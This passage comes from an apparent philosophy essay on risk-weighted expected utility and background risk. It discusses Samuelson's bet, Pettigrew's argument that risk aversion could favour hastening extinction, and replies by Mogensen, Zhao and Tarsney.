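Many people face risks of this size. Mu and colleagues estimate that the value of a $100,000 investment in an index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. They conclude that, with realistic background risk, no theory can satisfy three postulates together: people are risk averse about small gambles, they respect stochastic dominance, and they take background risk into account.

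People do turn down small gambles. In one survey that Mu and colleagues cite, the clients of a US bank had a median wealth of over $10 million, and 71% rejected a hypothetical coin toss to win $550 or lose $500. Since few theorists want to give up stochastic dominance, Mu and colleagues attribute such refusals to narrow framing, which means judging each risk separately.

REU theory respects stochastic dominance, so the result applies to it whatever the risk function. This supports much of Thoma's conclusion without relying on resolute choice. When Samuelson offers his colleague a bet, the colleague only has to take into account that his wealth is already uncertain, and doesn't have to adopt a plan or keep to one. With enough unresolved background risk, the last of Stefánsson's successive selves would also accept his bet, and the earlier ones would lose their reason to refuse.

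Thoma would still need her second premise, because the colleague must take the background risk into account when he decides. The background risk must also be independent of the bet and large compared with the stakes. For the Laplace and logistic distributions, stakes ten times as high require ten times as much background risk.

The result goes further than Thoma does in that it supports taking gambles with a positive expected monetary value, even for an expected utility maximizer with concave utility. It gives no reason to prefer expected utility theory to REU theory, since it implies that neither allows much caution about small bets.

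### Sophisticated choice with and without background risk

Wilkinson finds that long series can also affect sophisticated choosers. He changes the donor's safe option so that it has a 90% chance of curing one person. In her last decision, a sophisticated donor compares the two options on their own and takes the safer one. Earlier, she predicts that she will make many more safe donations, each slightly risky. If there are enough of them, their combined background risk makes lobbying the better choice.

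Sophisticated choosers therefore agree with expected value theory early in life and depart from it near the end. Wilkinson compares this to the standard advice to move savings into safer investments as retirement approaches. But if the donor's risk function is r(p) = p² and she faces no other uncertainty, she will prefer lobbying only while more than about 730,000 later donations remain. In a real life, risk aversion would have to fade mostly because of other background risks.

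The sophisticated colleague, by contrast, refuses all of Samuelson's hundred bets. He expects to refuse the later bets, and refusing leaves his wealth unchanged, so they add no background risk. Theorem 4 therefore does not apply to him, since it requires the later gambles to be risky. But if his wealth is uncertain for some other reason, with a standard deviation of about $90 or more, he will accept the last bet. He will then accept the earlier ones too, because each bet he expects to take later adds to the background risk.

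## Whether the argument reaches gambles on the long-term future

Thoma claims only that risk aversion fades for small stakes. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority or the main one, recommend some of the largest gambles there are. They usually argue from expected value. The future could contain so many people that even a tiny improvement in its prospects outweighs anything we could do for people alive today. Nick Bostrom, for instance, estimates that civilization might eventually support 10⁵² lives. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) recounts that Bostrom gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right and still concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives.

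An argument of this kind assumes that we should be neutral about risk. If REU theory is correct, a risk-averse person may reject that assumption, and what she should then do can be surprising.

### Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a donor with three options. She can do nothing. She can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the risk of extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000. Or she can give to the Quiet End Foundation, which raises that risk by the same amount by working towards a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew measures value in years of extremely happy human life and considers four possible futures:

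| Future | Value | Probability if she does nothing | Weight in REU with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

When a donation changes the risk of extinction, the other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund therefore adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation. Saving a hundred young children with the same money would add about 7,000 life-years, and those years would be less happy.

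The ranking reverses under REU theory with r(p) = p^1.5. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but this risk-averse function greatly reduces the weight of the happy future, which is the best outcome, and increases the weight of the miserable future, which is the worst. The miserable future ends up with almost five times the weight of the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so the Quiet End Foundation ranks first and the Happy Future Fund last.

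With these numbers, the switch comes at an exponent of about 1.41, which is not extreme caution. Someone with an exponent of 1.5 would value a coin toss between seeing 100 new species of bird and seeing none as highly as a guaranteed 35. Samuelson's colleague, with r(p) = p², is more cautious still.

Pettigrew shows that the ranking stays the same under large changes in the risk of extinction and in how far a donation can shift that risk. However, the ranking would change if the miserable future were much less likely. If its probability were 1 in a billion, the mediocre futures alone would justify preventing extinction, for any exponent up to about 200. The ranking also depends on how unlikely the happy future is. If the happy and miserable futures had probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, still in a ratio of 100 to 1, the switch would come at an exponent of about 3.

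Risk aversion favours extinction in Pettigrew's argument only because the future might be terrible. If survival were sure to be good, extinction would be the worst outcome, and a donor with r(p) = p² who thought survival 99% likely would give a small reduction in the risk of extinction almost twice the weight that expected value theory gives it. The Quiet End Foundation reduces the chance of a miserable future indirectly, by making extinction more likely, and the reduction is only about 1 in a trillion. A charity that achieved the same reduction by turning that future into a mediocre one would score higher, because it would leave the chance of a happy future intact. Pettigrew also considers charities that improve the future if there is one as well as changing the risk of extinction, and finds that their ranking depends on the exact degree of risk aversion.

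One could also take the result as a reason to reject REU theory. Much of the theory's support comes from intuitions about cases such as Allais's, and few people would end humanity to avoid a 1-in-10-million chance of misery when happiness was far more likely. But expected value theory also has unwelcome implications about the far future, as Bostrom's calculation shows. Pettigrew does not say which premise to reject, though he expects many readers to blame the longtermist's account of value or the assumption that only consequences matter.

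### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example about eight hikers roped together. Their leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a stretch where one fall would badly injure the whole group. The hikers agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three are cautious enough to prefer going down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a risk-neutral donor might have to choose as a cautious one would.

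Buchak had already defended the stronger principle that, when we do not know a person's attitude to risk, we should choose for them using the most cautious reasonable attitude (Mogensen 2024, *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*). Buchak applies this to future generations, mainly in discussing climate change, and suggests that a risk function with r(0.5) = 1/6 is close to the limit of reasonable caution. A power function with this value has an exponent of about 2.6, well above the point at which Pettigrew's model favours extinction.

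Mogensen objects that respect for people's attitudes to risk does not support applying a cautious risk function to total welfare. In his example, which uses Allais's lotteries, Afryea and Beom-seok both have the usual preferences, for L4 over L3 and for L1 over L2. We can give Afryea L4 and Beom-seok L1, or give Afryea L3 and Beom-seok L2. Mogensen arranges the tickets so that, whichever is drawn, the two allocations produce the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which. Total welfare is therefore the same either way, and a rule based only on the total ranks the allocations equally. Yet both people prefer the first allocation. If we owe it to them to respect their attitudes to risk, we should work out each person's risk-weighted welfare first and then combine the results.

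Pettigrew answered in 2023 that we must justify only our choice of risk function to others, since morality may settle the values and the norms of rational belief may settle the probabilities. Mogensen replies that this would be little comfort to Afryea and Beom-seok. The allocation they both reject does as well as the other on every risk function, so telling them that we used their risk function does not explain why we ignored their preference.

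But Mogensen's own method fails when the choice affects who will exist, because a person who exists in only some outcomes has no welfare level in the others, which leaves her risk-weighted welfare undefined. Mogensen finds it incredible that people who never exist have a welfare of zero. Counting only people who are certain to exist would leave out almost everybody in the far future. He also tests a rule that evaluates each person's prospects given that a particular population exists, then applies the risk function across the possible populations. In his example, adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome, and changing nothing else, lowers an option's score from 6.67 to 4.56.

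Mogensen concludes that respect for others' attitudes to risk may have little bearing on the long-run future. This is a good answer to the argument about the hikers, but it does not affect Pettigrew's first argument, because a risk-averse donor who relies on her own risk function does not need a principle about other people's attitudes to risk.

### Looking for a long run

A long-run argument would be a reply to that donor if it gave her reason to be nearly risk-neutral about such gambles. Suppose she can save one life for certain or take a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving a million. The gamble saves ten lives on average, but with r(p) = p² it scores only 0.0001, against 1 for the safe option. If she faced this choice repeatedly, with independent results, always gambling would score higher than always choosing the safe option after about 11,100 repetitions.

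Even then, she would have an 89% chance of saving nobody, whereas the safe option would have saved 11,100 people. Samuelson's colleague wanted a hundred bets because he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead. The donor would need about 300,000 repetitions to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead.

A large foundation might conceivably make that many grants, but their results would also have to be independent. If a single event decided all 11,100 gambles, the donor would have a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving 11.1 billion people. That scores about 1.1, against 11,100 for the safe option, the same ratio as for one gamble. Zhao makes this point about Samuelson's bets, arguing that nobody who refused a single bet would accept a hundred if one coin toss settled them all.

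Attempts to prevent extinction are much closer to the single coin toss. A thousand donations that each lower the risk by 1 in 100,000 together lower it by 1 in 100, and Pettigrew's ranking holds for a shift of that size. Even if some donations address separate dangers, such as asteroids and pandemics, any one of these could end the same future, so the benefit of preventing one depends on whether the others are prevented too.

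Buchak's work on charitable giving also shows why independence matters. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), she argues that risk aversion can be a good reason to divide a donation between charities. Suppose each $50 given to either of two charities has an even chance of curing two people and otherwise cures nobody. If all the money given to one charity succeeds or fails together, giving $100 to one charity has an REU of 1 when r(p) = p². Splitting the money between two charities with independent outcomes raises the REU to 1.25, although the expected number of cures is still two. The benefit disappears if the two charities succeed or fail together.

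Thoma's other conditions do not hold either. Nothing else a donor does has stakes comparable to humanity's survival, so a gamble on that survival is an extreme case of the high-stakes exception that Wilkinson defends. Thoma's resolute agent carries out a plan for her own life, but humanity's survival depends on many people and governments over a very long time, and none of them can commit the others to a plan.

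### Choosing for everyone at once

To get round the lack of a single planner, Zhao suggests that each of us should follow the rule we would most like everyone to follow. In his example, a disease control agency can save 400 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 1,000. With r(p) = p², the gamble scores 250, so an agency that considers its decision in isolation will save the 400. If eight agencies face the same choice and their results are independent, eight gambles score about 3,214, against 3,200 for eight safe choices. The agencies would therefore prefer a rule under which they all gamble.

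An agency might object that it does not control the others. If it cares about everybody's lives, it will still prefer the gamble once it knows that two other agencies are taking theirs. But if each agency expects the others to choose the safe option, they all will, and the result is worse by their own standards. Zhao argues that an agency that departs from the best rule makes an exception for itself that it could not justify to the others. This argument appeals to fairness between agents, so it may not persuade someone who cares only about consequences.

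Pooling decisions in this way extends the long-run argument to more gambles. A gamble with a million lives would far outweigh everything else in an ordinary person's life, but it might not stand out among all the decisions that governments and charities make. A gamble with humanity's survival would still stand out, and Zhao concedes that his argument fails when one decision far outweighs the rest. Pooling also doesn't make attempts to secure survival independent of one another. If all eight agencies relied on the same untested vaccine, their gambles would score 2,000 together, and they would be right to prefer the safe rule. Cautious people choosing a rule for everyone could likewise decide to maximize expected value in general but make an exception for gambles on extinction.

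Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) raises a related question, which she calls the moral proxy problem. When a machine makes risky choices on people's behalf, its designers must decide whether it should choose from the standpoint of each user or of those responsible for all the choices together, such as a manufacturer or regulator. If the eight agencies used the same program, each might want it to choose the safe option, while a regulator responsible for all eight would want it to gamble. Provided that the machines' results are independent, the regulator is in the position Thoma's earlier argument describes, since it faces many similar choices and can settle them all in advance.

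### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney's argument for risk neutrality applies even to a single choice. He considers people who care at least partly about the total amount of value in the world, and who are deeply uncertain about that total whatever they do. *Layman's summary of resolving Pascallian decision problems* gives the example of an unexplored part of the galaxy that might contain vast suffering or happiness. Tarsney proves that enough uncertainty of this kind makes an option with higher expected value stochastically dominant, as Mu and colleagues found for personal wealth. The uncertainty must be independent of the choice, and the probabilities of extreme totals must not fall too quickly. Under these conditions, REU theory must recommend the same option for any strictly increasing risk function.

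The theorem of Mu and colleagues shows how much uncertainty about the rest of the world is needed for a given gamble to dominate the safer option. If the value of the rest of the world follows a Laplace distribution, a standard deviation of about 141,000 lives is enough for a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving a million people to dominate saving one person for certain. An impartial person's uncertainty about the whole world is surely greater than that.

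In Pettigrew's model, preventing extinction dominates both hastening it and doing nothing once the standard deviation reaches about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ happy life-years, roughly a third of the value of the long happy future. No series of human choices could supply so much uncertainty, because it would take about 2 × 10²⁶ of the million-life gambles, even at 70 years per life saved. Uncertainty about whether other civilizations exist, and whether they are happy, might supply it. That possibility is a serious problem for Pettigrew's argument, because he addresses people who judge an outcome by its total happiness, and they have no obvious reason to count only human happiness.

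Tarsney does not think that this leads fully back to expected value. An option whose advantage depends on a very small chance of an enormous prize needs far more background uncertainty to be dominant, and a larger prize cannot compensate for too little uncertainty. For any target for the total value of the world, giving up one certain life means missing the target whenever the rest of the world falls short of it by less than one life. A gamble with probability p of winning can add at most p to the chance of reaching the target. The gamble can therefore be dominant only if, for every target, the chance of falling short by less than one life is at most p. If p is 10⁻³⁰, a figure Tarsney uses as an example, the uncertainty must be spread over at least 10³⁰ lives. How small a probability must be before a person may ignore it thus depends on how uncertain she is about the value of the rest of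 the world.

Tarsney also proposes that rationality rules out only stochastically dominated options. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave two options unranked whenever neither dominates the other. Tarsney admits that, without background uncertainty, his theory would not require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. But the objection does not affect the results about Pettigrew's donor, which need only the weaker claim that nobody should choose a dominated option. Tarsney has a further paper on moral decisions under background uncertainty, *Expected Value, to a Point*, forthcoming in *Noûs*.

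It may also seem strange that the happiness of distant aliens should affect whether we try to prevent human extinction. A donor who cares only about the difference she makes can ignore the aliens, and Pettigrew's argument still applies to her. But an REU maximizer who cares about the total cannot easily ignore them, at least if she accepts, as Buchak does, that people should ultimately be solving the grand-world problem.

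The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because some of our uncertainty about the rest of the universe is also about our own future. If advanced civilizations tend to end in misery, the worst human futures are most likely when things are already going badly elsewhere. A cautious donor who suspects this has another reason to fear a long future, and Tarsney's theorems do not apply to that part of her uncertainty.
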